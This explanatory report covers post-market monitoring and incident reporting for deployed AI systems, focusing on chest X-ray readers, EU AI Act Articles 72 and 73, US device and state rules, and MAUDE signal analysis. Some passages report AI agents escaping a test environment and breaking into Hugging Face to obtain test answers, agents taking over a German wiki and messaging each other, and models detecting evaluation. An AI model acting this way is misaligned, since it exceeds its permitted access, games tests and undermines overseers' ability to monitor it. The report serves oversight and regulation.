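# Stress Tests and Adverse Event Tracking for Deployed AI Systems

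## What post-market monitoring is and why it is needed

Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data on a system after people have begun to use it. It is meant to show whether the system stays safe and accurate in ordinary use, and to catch problems that testing missed. European medical device law calls it post-market surveillance, while American standards staff call it post-deployment monitoring. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU rule, which requires manufacturers to keep up "a systematic procedure to proactively collect and review experience" with their devices, so waiting for complaints is not enough.

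Most of the monitoring work falls to the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, for example a hospital or a bank, uses the system in its own work.

### One chest X-ray reader, from use to fix

Tuberculosis screening programmes often have X-ray machines but no radiologist. The World Health Organization therefore recommends three software products that can read the images instead, including INSIGHT CXR from the South Korean company Lunit. The software gives each chest X-ray an abnormality score between 0 and 1. The programme chooses a cut-off, and people whose X-rays score above it get a laboratory test.

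Monitoring such a system is a repeating cycle. Using the system produces data, such as scores, referrals, laboratory results and complaints from staff. Someone searches the data for a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a problem and justifies an investigation. For example, the number of people sent to the laboratory might jump by a third in one month because more sick people came, the clinic bought a new X-ray machine, or the software changed. An investigation finds the cause, and a new evaluation measures how the system now performs. The provider or deployer then fixes the system, withdraws it or leaves it alone, and monitoring continues.

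*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) evaluated such a jump. The study ran an older and a newer version of the software on stored X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis. At a cut-off of 0.217, the older version flagged 1,568 people and caught 253 of the 280 cases. At the same cut-off, the newer version flagged 2,138 people and caught 270 cases, which means 570 more laboratory tests for 17 more cases. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears, fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. The newer version was slightly better overall at telling the sick from the healthy, but it gave higher scores to almost everybody. Raising the cut-off to 0.480 corrected for this. The newer version then caught 253 cases, the same number as the older one, and flagged 1,633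 people.

Codlin and colleagues looked for this shift because studies of the other two recommended products had found similar ones, not because a live programme had raised an alarm. They complain that developers give users little guidance on what changes between versions. The shift can also go the other way. In CAD4TB, another of the three products, a cut-off of 40 on a 100-point scale caught 79.8% of cases in version 5, 88.9% in version 6 and 66.7% in version 7, according to *CAD4TB software updates*. A programme that kept this cut-off when it moved to version 7 would have missed a third of its cases. Its laboratory bill would also have fallen, and a manager might well have taken that as a good sign.

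*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform for detecting such a change as it happens, using two commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The platform tracked whether incoming images looked unusual, whether the AI reported each finding more or less often than expected, and how often human readers agreed with it. None of these measures requires a confirmed diagnosis, so the signal can come early; results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. But the team replayed old images and did not test what a hospital would do with an alert, and some of the authors work for the platform's maker.

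The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that runs 17 radiology algorithms of its own, provides better evidence of monitoring that led staff to act on problems in clinical practice, though none of its algorithms reads chest X-rays. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two algorithms whose weekly run counts dropped to zero. In one case, technologists had renamed a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the software, and staff rewrote the routing rules. In the other, changes to the computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic withdrew it permanently because a substitute was already in service.

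Withdrawal can also take the form of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation.

Some further terms belong to the loop:

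- An adverse event is a harm, or a malfunction that could cause harm, that occurs while a system is in use, whether or not anyone has shown that the system caused it. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* describes a lung nodule that qXR, the last of the three recommended products, missed and that later proved to be cancer. If a patient goes home untreated after such a miss, that is an adverse event.
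- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a radiologist spots the nodule in time.
- Exposure is the amount of use against which one counts events. Ten missed tumours in a thousand scans and ten in a million call for different responses.
- Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers.
- A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to test the system again. A new software version is an obvious candidate.

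*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds for the same purpose, and treats retraining as an option once the cause is known, not as an automatic response. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* notes that scanner updates, which alter the images an AI receives, are sometimes irreversible, so a hospital cannot always return to its earlier setup.

### Origins in drug safety

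In 1961 *The Lancet* printed a short letter from an Australian doctor, William McBride, who had noticed severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. Testing before sale had not revealed the danger. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected drug reactions to a central office, and other countries set up similar schemes. The reasoning was that an office collecting thousands of reports may notice a pattern that a doctor who sees only one case would miss. Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles built similar reporting systems.

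Several assumptions behind these systems fit AI badly. A drug remains the same molecule, whereas software changes while keeping the same brand name. Codlin and colleagues note that makers of tuberculosis tests, by contrast, usually rename a test when they improve it. An event report that names the software but not the version may therefore refer to either of two rather different systems. When the provider hosts the software centrally, an update can reach every user at once. Any fault in it then affects them all at the same time, and no group remains on the old version for comparison.

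Investigators of a faulty device also expect to reproduce the fault. Systems that generate text often give different outputs for the same input, so a failure may not reappear on the second try. The investigator has to run the input many times and estimate how often the system fails. This problem will soon arise in chest radiology. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a tool from Aidoc that writes preliminary report text from chest X-rays.

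A medicine also has approved indications, and a chest X-ray reader has a stated purpose, so a reviewer can tell when someone has used either outside its intended use. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, has an appendix on the misdiagnosis of children by AI outside its intended use. People use a general-purpose language model for homework, legal drafting and medical questions alike, so it has no single purpose against which to judge an error and no single unit of exposure.

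A last mismatch is in what device surveillance tracks. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* observes that it concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, and much less on whether performance holds up. An AI that slowly becomes less accurate may never malfunction in that sense, because each missed nodule looks like an ordinary mistake.

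### Why testing before release is not enough

Accuracy on stored images does not guarantee benefit to patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at five NHS trusts with 93,326 chest X-rays. The AI moved suspicious images to the front of the reporting queue on some days but not on others. With prioritisation, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing the software alone could not have shown this result, which the researchers suspect arose because the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports.

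Testing before release can miss rare failures that would happen many times in wide use. If an AI system that reads chest X-rays fails dangerously on one scan in 10,000, a test on 2,708 images has about a 76% chance of including no such failure ((1 − 1/10,000)^2,708). England takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, and the same flaw would cause about 700 failures a year at that volume. *Have Current Systems of Pharmacovigilance Had Their Day?* gives the same reason for studying medicines after they go on sale.

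Many products also reach the market with little testing. Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues examined, 505 had a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and for 180 the information was missing. Makers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a study and 7.8% of those without. Much of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups. After adjusting for those differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, with widely overlapping margins of error.

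*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason specific to recent AI. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

That publication, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides monitoring into six categories, though NIST acknowledges that they overlap somewhat. The right-hand column below applies them to an example, an AI system that reads chest X-rays.

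| Category | Question | For a chest X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of tuberculosis cases caught after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Whether images reach the software and results come back |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often radiologists accept or reject findings |
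| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with images |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Use on children where the approval covers adults only |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether screening reaches poorer districts |

Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025, they held three online workshops, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. Those figures add up to 216, though the publication gives a total of over 250. They extended their reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the papers and workshops by theme.

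Rao and colleagues describe practitioners' opinions and difficulties but do not test any monitoring method. They report that people agree monitoring is necessary, but that validated methods and shared terms are still immature. Participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, how often to do it, and who should act on what it finds. They also talked about human factors proportionally more than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

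### Who holds which data

Part of the difficulty is that no single party has all the relevant information. The provider of an AI system that reads chest X-rays knows the version history, the original test results and the complaints from all its customers, but usually not what happened to the patients. The hospital has the images, the scanner settings and the later diagnoses, but only for its own patients, and it may see too few errors to notice a pattern. The radiologist knows whether she believed the output, but often nobody records this. At the Mayo Clinic, for instance, radiologists can look at some results and use them without clicking "accept".

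Regulators mostly hold event reports, safety notices and recall records that others send them, and these can leave out a lot. In the tables of Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching entry in the FDA's database of event reports or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. A regulator who relied on those two sources would have had no warning for about half of the recalls, although some entries may exist under names that the search failed to match.

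EU law gives the provider the main responsibility for monitoring, including the duty to report serious incidents to the authorities by deadlines that depend on the harm. Deployers must watch the outputs, inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Beyond these legal duties, fourteen experts from the European Society of Radiology, polled by Cuocolo and colleagues, want providers to publish baseline accuracy with its margin of error, review performance with deployers about every 6 to 12 months, and let every deployer request pooled data from all sites. They also want hospitals to collect the data as institutions rather than depend on volunteers. In an earlier survey by the society, only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules.

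Monitoring data can also be lost. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days. The team tried to collect one site's data after that, and lost two of the three kinds of signal there. The loss could be more lasting if AI begins to report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals now find errors partly by comparing one reader with another, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that this check would be lost. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images the AI called normal.

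### What happened and what could happen

The methods described so far, such as event tracking, depend on something having already gone wrong or started to. A stress test examines how a system behaves under severe but plausible conditions, and it can take place before anyone meets those conditions in practice.

Another episode at the Mayo Clinic shows why a deployer would want both stress tests and monitoring. During 2024, an algorithm that outlines arteries of the head and neck failed increasingly often. When it failed, specialists had to do the outlining from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. They filed reports, but each case looked unique, and only the annual review revealed that new CT scanners were producing larger images with thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. A stress test with oversized images would probably have exposed the weakness before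 the first such scanner arrived. But few testers would have thought to check for the renamed scan that stopped a different algorithm, which a simple weekly count caught.

Dividing the number of recorded events by the amount of use shows how often a failure occurs. A stress test can't show this because the tester chose the conditions, but it can show how severe a failure gets without exposing a patient to it. Rao and colleagues recommend using findings from real use to update pre-release tests. For the Mayo algorithm, that would mean adding oversized images to the test set of every later version.

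## Which events must be reported, to whom and how fast

Regulators learn of most failures from the companies and hospitals involved, so what they learn depends largely on which events the law requires those parties to report. The European Union has the widest set of rules. The United States has a long-standing federal reporting system for medical devices and, more recently, state laws for the largest AI developers and for companion chatbots.

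### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve purposes that the Act lists in its Annex III, among them recruitment, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, includes the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

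- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers only events that lead to harm, so it excludes near misses. If a triage model ranks a heart attack as non-urgent and a nurse notices in time, no one has to file a serious incident report with the authorities. Article 20 of the Act partly fills this gap. A provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities immediately, even if no one has been harmed, but the provider judges what counts as such a risk.

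Article 72 requires the provider to routinely collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers supply, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. A slow loss of accuracy should therefore show up in the provider's own files even if it never causes a reportable incident.

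### When the clock starts

The European Union's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days to the authority of the country where it happened. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspecting a link is enough. A provider still investigating at the deadline can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

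The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that deploys an AI system will usually know of a death before the system's provider does. If the hospital's knowledge starts the clock, a provider that hears of the death nine days later has one day left of the 10 allowed for deaths. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) doesn't settle whose awareness counts, because it mentions only the provider's when it sets out the three deadlines but names both parties in a passage on infrastructure. It does limit the delay, since deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission reads as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

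The Commission's draft counts an incident as a cause of harm if the harm probably would not have occurred without it. This applies even when a human decision leads to the harm. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft excludes harm from uses nobody could reasonably have foreseen and from unexpected user errors.

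The draft also clarifies what counts as "serious". Serious harm to health includes a longer stay in hospital. Damage to property must make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission narrows the Act considerably on fundamental rights by counting only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

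After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. Under the draft, software updates and changes to log files may count as such alterations. This could delay an urgent fix to a live hospital system, although the provider does not have to wait for permission after giving notice. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

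The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), contains only the draft. The law has since changed, so a final version would have to differ from the draft in places.

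### What the 2026 amendment did

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Online guides to the AI Act disagree on whether the postponement covers monitoring and incident reporting.

As worded, the amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so both articles are formally in force.

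However, Articles 72 and 73 apply to almost no systems yet, and the better reading is that the first reports on high-risk systems will fall due in December 2027. Both articles cover providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The amended rule on older systems supports the same reading. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new dates, as every one on sale today has, the Act applies to its operators only once they significantly change its design after those dates. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they stay the same.) The amendment never states this conclusion, and someone could argue that lawmakers left Articles 72 and 73 alone because they wanted them to apply now. But providers would then be reporting on a category whose definition has no legal force yet.

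The duties of deployers that the previous section described, such as watching outputs and keeping logs, are in Section 3 and wait as well.

The European Union also changed the duties themselves. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, rather than issue a binding one. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider will in most cases report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which then informs the national authority. The Act's reporting duties no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching duties to the machinery rules by August 2028. The 2025 draft guidance still lists machinery under Article 73.

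### General-purpose models

One reporting duty in the AI Act does operate today. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act gives no number of days. A voluntary code of practice does, and the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way of showing compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for a first report:

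- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, which can include near misses. The AI Office therefore learns about near misses mainly as background to actual incidents.

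A case from 2026 exposed a gap in this schedule. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts there, passing messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed an incident report with the Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, and neither side said which duty it fell under. Nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm. OpenAI had five days to report if the takeover was a cybersecurity breach, but no deadline clearly applied if it was only unintended model behaviour.

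### American rules

The oldest American system covers medical devices. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They have 30 calendar days, or 5 working days when the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

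State laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use a much narrower trigger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. All three define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The definition has four parts:

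- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

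California's SB 243 requires a yearly report, whether or not anything went wrong, instead of a report after each event. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations to meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

The table compares these rules and adds EU medical device law because the AI Act defers to it. A later section covers the separate crash reporting rules for automated vehicles.

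| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | The four harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The four harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
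| EU medical device law | Device maker | Events that led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration in health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority | Safety notices only |
| US device rules: makers | Device maker | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Yes, with personal details removed |
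| US device rules: hospitals | Hospital | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days | FDA and maker for deaths; maker for injuries | Reports sent to the FDA, with personal details removed |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a police or public safety agency if danger is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary |
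| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | The same incidents; Illinois's SB 315 shares the definition | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| California SB 243 (from July 2027) | Companion chatbot operator | Number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | Once a year | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes, the office posts the data |

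### One death in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to rank arriving patients by urgency. Over three months, the model ranks 40 women over 70 as non-urgent because they have no chest pain, but they are having heart attacks. Staff notice 33 in time. Six more recover after extra days in hospital, and one dies in the waiting room.

In the EU the model is probably a medical device, in which case the maker would report the death under device law within 10 days. It would also report the other cases, including the 33 near misses, because each might have led to a death. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires a report only for infringements of fundamental rights. Ranking older women too low would qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Forty patients in one hospital might not be enough, but the same flaw in 200 hospitals could be,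 and the maker would then have to send a second report to a different authority.

If the model is not a medical device, it still falls under Annex III as a triage system, and Article 73 applies in full once the postponed rules take effect. The hospital tells the provider within 24 hours. The provider reports the death within 10 days and the six longer hospital stays within 15. The near misses do not have to be reported, though they are most of the evidence that the model fails a particular group.

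In the United States, the hospital has 10 working days to report the death to the FDA and the maker. The six survivors count as serious injuries if their condition was life-threatening, caused permanent damage or needed treatment to prevent it. The maker has 30 days to report these cases, and must also report the 33 near misses as malfunctions because a repeat could easily kill. These rules apply only if the model is legally a device. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from them because it doesn't count as a device if clinicians can check the basis for its advice themselves.

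The state laws for frontier developers would not apply, because the hospital's supplier is unlikely to be one and a wrong ranking involves neither stolen weights nor a loss of control. If the supplier had built its product on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, that model's provider might have to report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. SB 243 would not apply either, because a triage model is not a companion chatbot.

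So the same 40 events could mean 40 reportable cases under EU device law, seven under Article 73 and none under SB 53.

### Where to set the threshold

The European Commission defends a high reporting threshold on the grounds that, without one, authorities would receive a flow of reports that call for no action. If every malfunction that could cause harm were reportable, the hypothetical rare chest X-ray flaw from the previous section could alone produce about 700 reports a year in England. An authority with seven days to respond to each would have little time for other work.

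Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn of 50 deaths without a report. They test the American definition on an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. No one was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena think it arguable that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. They find it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and conclude that the break-in was arguably not reportable. They criticise the law for requiring a report only when the developer already knows how dangerous an event was, since the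 purpose of reporting is to find that out.

Europe's rules may apply more broadly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same break-in was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. But TNW suggests that the reporting duty in Article 55 may not have applied, because it begins when a model goes on the market and OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to a research model it had never released.

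Slow harms are harder to fit under any of these definitions. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that an incident involves one system, one failure and one cause, when some serious harms build up over many events or arise from interactions between systems.

The problem exists even with a single system. Suppose a triage model is documented as recognising 85% of urgent cases, but its real rate slips to 80%. Out of every 100 urgent patients it now misses 20, of whom 15 would have been missed anyway. If the incident is the drop in accuracy, the chance that it caused any particular miss is 25%, so no single case meets the Commission's test that the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise. But the draft also lists plain misclassifications as incidents. On that reading, every miss that seriously harms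 a patient is reportable, including the 15 that the documented rate predicts. The authority would receive either no reports of the decline or many reports of ordinary errors, and the final guidance ought to specify which reading applies. A better way to catch the decline is to report the rate itself, which Article 72 already requires the provider to track.

Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a short notice for a wide range of events, including near misses and failed safeguards, and long reports only for grave ones. Less urgent events could go into periodic summaries, anonymised and combined. This would address much of the Commission's concern about volume. Regulators can require reports of near misses, as the device rules do, but those rules also bring in very large numbers of reports. The next section looks at what people have learned from them.

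A lower reporting threshold does not help if the provider fails to notice the event. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover. The code of practice addresses this problem by requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Regulators can also ask providers about incidents directly. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

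## How event reports are collected and searched for warning signs

The FDA publishes reports from American device makers and hospitals in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. The device rules cover even malfunctions that hurt nobody, so MAUDE is a good example of what a low reporting threshold brings in.

### From the ward to the database

Suppose an AI system overlooks a nodule on a chest X-ray, and so does the radiologist checking the image. Eight months later, a CT scan shows lung cancer. The doctor who ordered the scan has no particular reason to look at the old X-ray. If she does, she may well blame the radiologist rather than the AI system. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, give this failure to connect an event with a device as one reason device events go unreported. Staff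 may also not know how to report events, or may work where nobody reports them.

If someone suspects the AI, the hospital has to decide whether it may have contributed to a serious injury. If the hospital thinks it did, or may have, it must tell the maker, which files its own report with the FDA. Individual doctors and patients have no duty to report, though they can use a voluntary form. Of the 266 reports on machine-learning devices that reached MAUDE between 2015 and October 2021, makers wrote 241, hospitals and other facilities wrote 11, and voluntary reporters wrote 14. So the maker usually judges whether its own algorithm was at fault, and researchers later read the maker's account.

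In five of those 266 reports, a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. One user reported delaying the trip to hospital because of the reading. The maker had stated on the label that the monitor does not detect heart attacks, and it attributed the events to use error.

The report form has fields for the device, the date and place of the event, the reporter's occupation and a free-text account. The reporter classes the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and standard codes describe the type of problem. The form has no fields for the image the AI read, the score it gave or the cut-off in use. MAUDE also doesn't mark which devices contain AI, so researchers find them by matching names and approval numbers against a separate FDA list, which the agency calls incomplete.

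Even the existing fields are often empty. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gathered 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. None of the reports said where the event happened. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Makers often can't fill the gaps later. The maker of a blood glucose meter, for example, noted that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

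The event type can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths. Both concerned users of that glucose meter, and nothing in either report suggested that the meter was the cause. In another case, HeartFlow's software, which models blood flow in the heart, gave a false negative for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury and then traced the error to an analyst. It was arguably right to report an injury, because the rules also cover events caused by user error and the patient did get a wrong result, though Babic and colleagues treat this as a misclassification. But a researcher who counts injuries by event type will attribute this one to the algorithm.

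Some makers send the FDA grouped reports, which leave out still more detail. For decades the agency let companies submit quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports, and in 2019 it announced the end of that programme. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that the FDA had continued the practice through undisclosed exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports the maker described an event with no identified device or use problem, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11% it wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. These figures cover devices of all kinds. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues followed, 552 were eligible for summary reporting of certain malfunctions.

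### Searching for signals when exposure is unknown

MAUDE does not record how many images a device has read, so analysts cannot calculate a miss rate from, say, 20 reports of missed findings. Drug safety analysts had the same problem and settled on disproportionality analysis. Using only the reports in the database, they check whether a problem makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on all the others.

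Take an invented database of 2,000 reports, 100 of them on one AI device:

| | Missed finding | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other devices | 100 | 1,800 | 1,900 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (20 ÷ 100) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,900) = 3.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning reports that mention the problem divided by reports that don't:

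ROR = (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,800) = 4.5

The two ratios are close when the problem makes up a small share of all reports. Chance is unlikely to explain the device's 20 reports of missed findings. It would have six if such reports were spread evenly over the database, and the 95% confidence interval for the ROR runs from about 2.6 to 7.6. The device would easily meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which counts a PRR of 2 or more as a signal if it is based on at least three reports and passes a simple statistical test.

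That is a reason to investigate, but it does not mean that the device misses findings 3.8 times as often as others. Suppose it read 1 million images and the other devices read 2 million in total. Its rate of reported misses would then be 20 per million images, less than half the others' rate of 50 per million.

The PRR can also change while the risk stays the same. If the maker fixes a bug that caused 50 of the 80 other reports, missed findings become 20 of 50 reports and the PRR doubles to 7.6, although the device misses no more than before. The PRR also depends on the comparison group. "All other devices" includes infusion pumps, which cannot miss a nodule, so an analyst would do better to compare the device with others that read images. Even then, one product can distort the result. Of the 266 machine-learning reports, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly because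 of mechanical faults, and any AI device would seem unusually prone to missed findings by comparison.

An investigator who gets such a signal would read the 20 reports, remove duplicates, check which software versions were involved, and ask the manufacturer how many images the device had analyzed.

Other methods rely less on how reporters coded the problem. Wang, Lyell and colleagues built text classifiers to find AI safety events in MAUDE, because having experts read each report is slow and expensive. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes a model that uses large public datasets to flag devices three, six or 12 months before a recall. Its developers had reported repeated catheter accidents to the FDA and, as far as they know, got only written acknowledgements. Because the model is trained on past recalls, it may well miss a device whose failures nobody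 reports.

### What the reports on AI devices describe

Many reports about AI devices describe problems that have little to do with the AI. In 82% of the 266 reports, the main problem was getting data into the device, for example because a scanner stopped halfway, while algorithm errors were the main problem in 25. Other reports contain too little detail to judge. Babic and colleagues found it hard to tell, from reports on a laboratory system that identifies bacteria, how serious the errors were or whether the AI had caused them. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* identifies at least 115 reports that mention software, algorithms or programming, among 1,401 filed between 2021 and October 2025.

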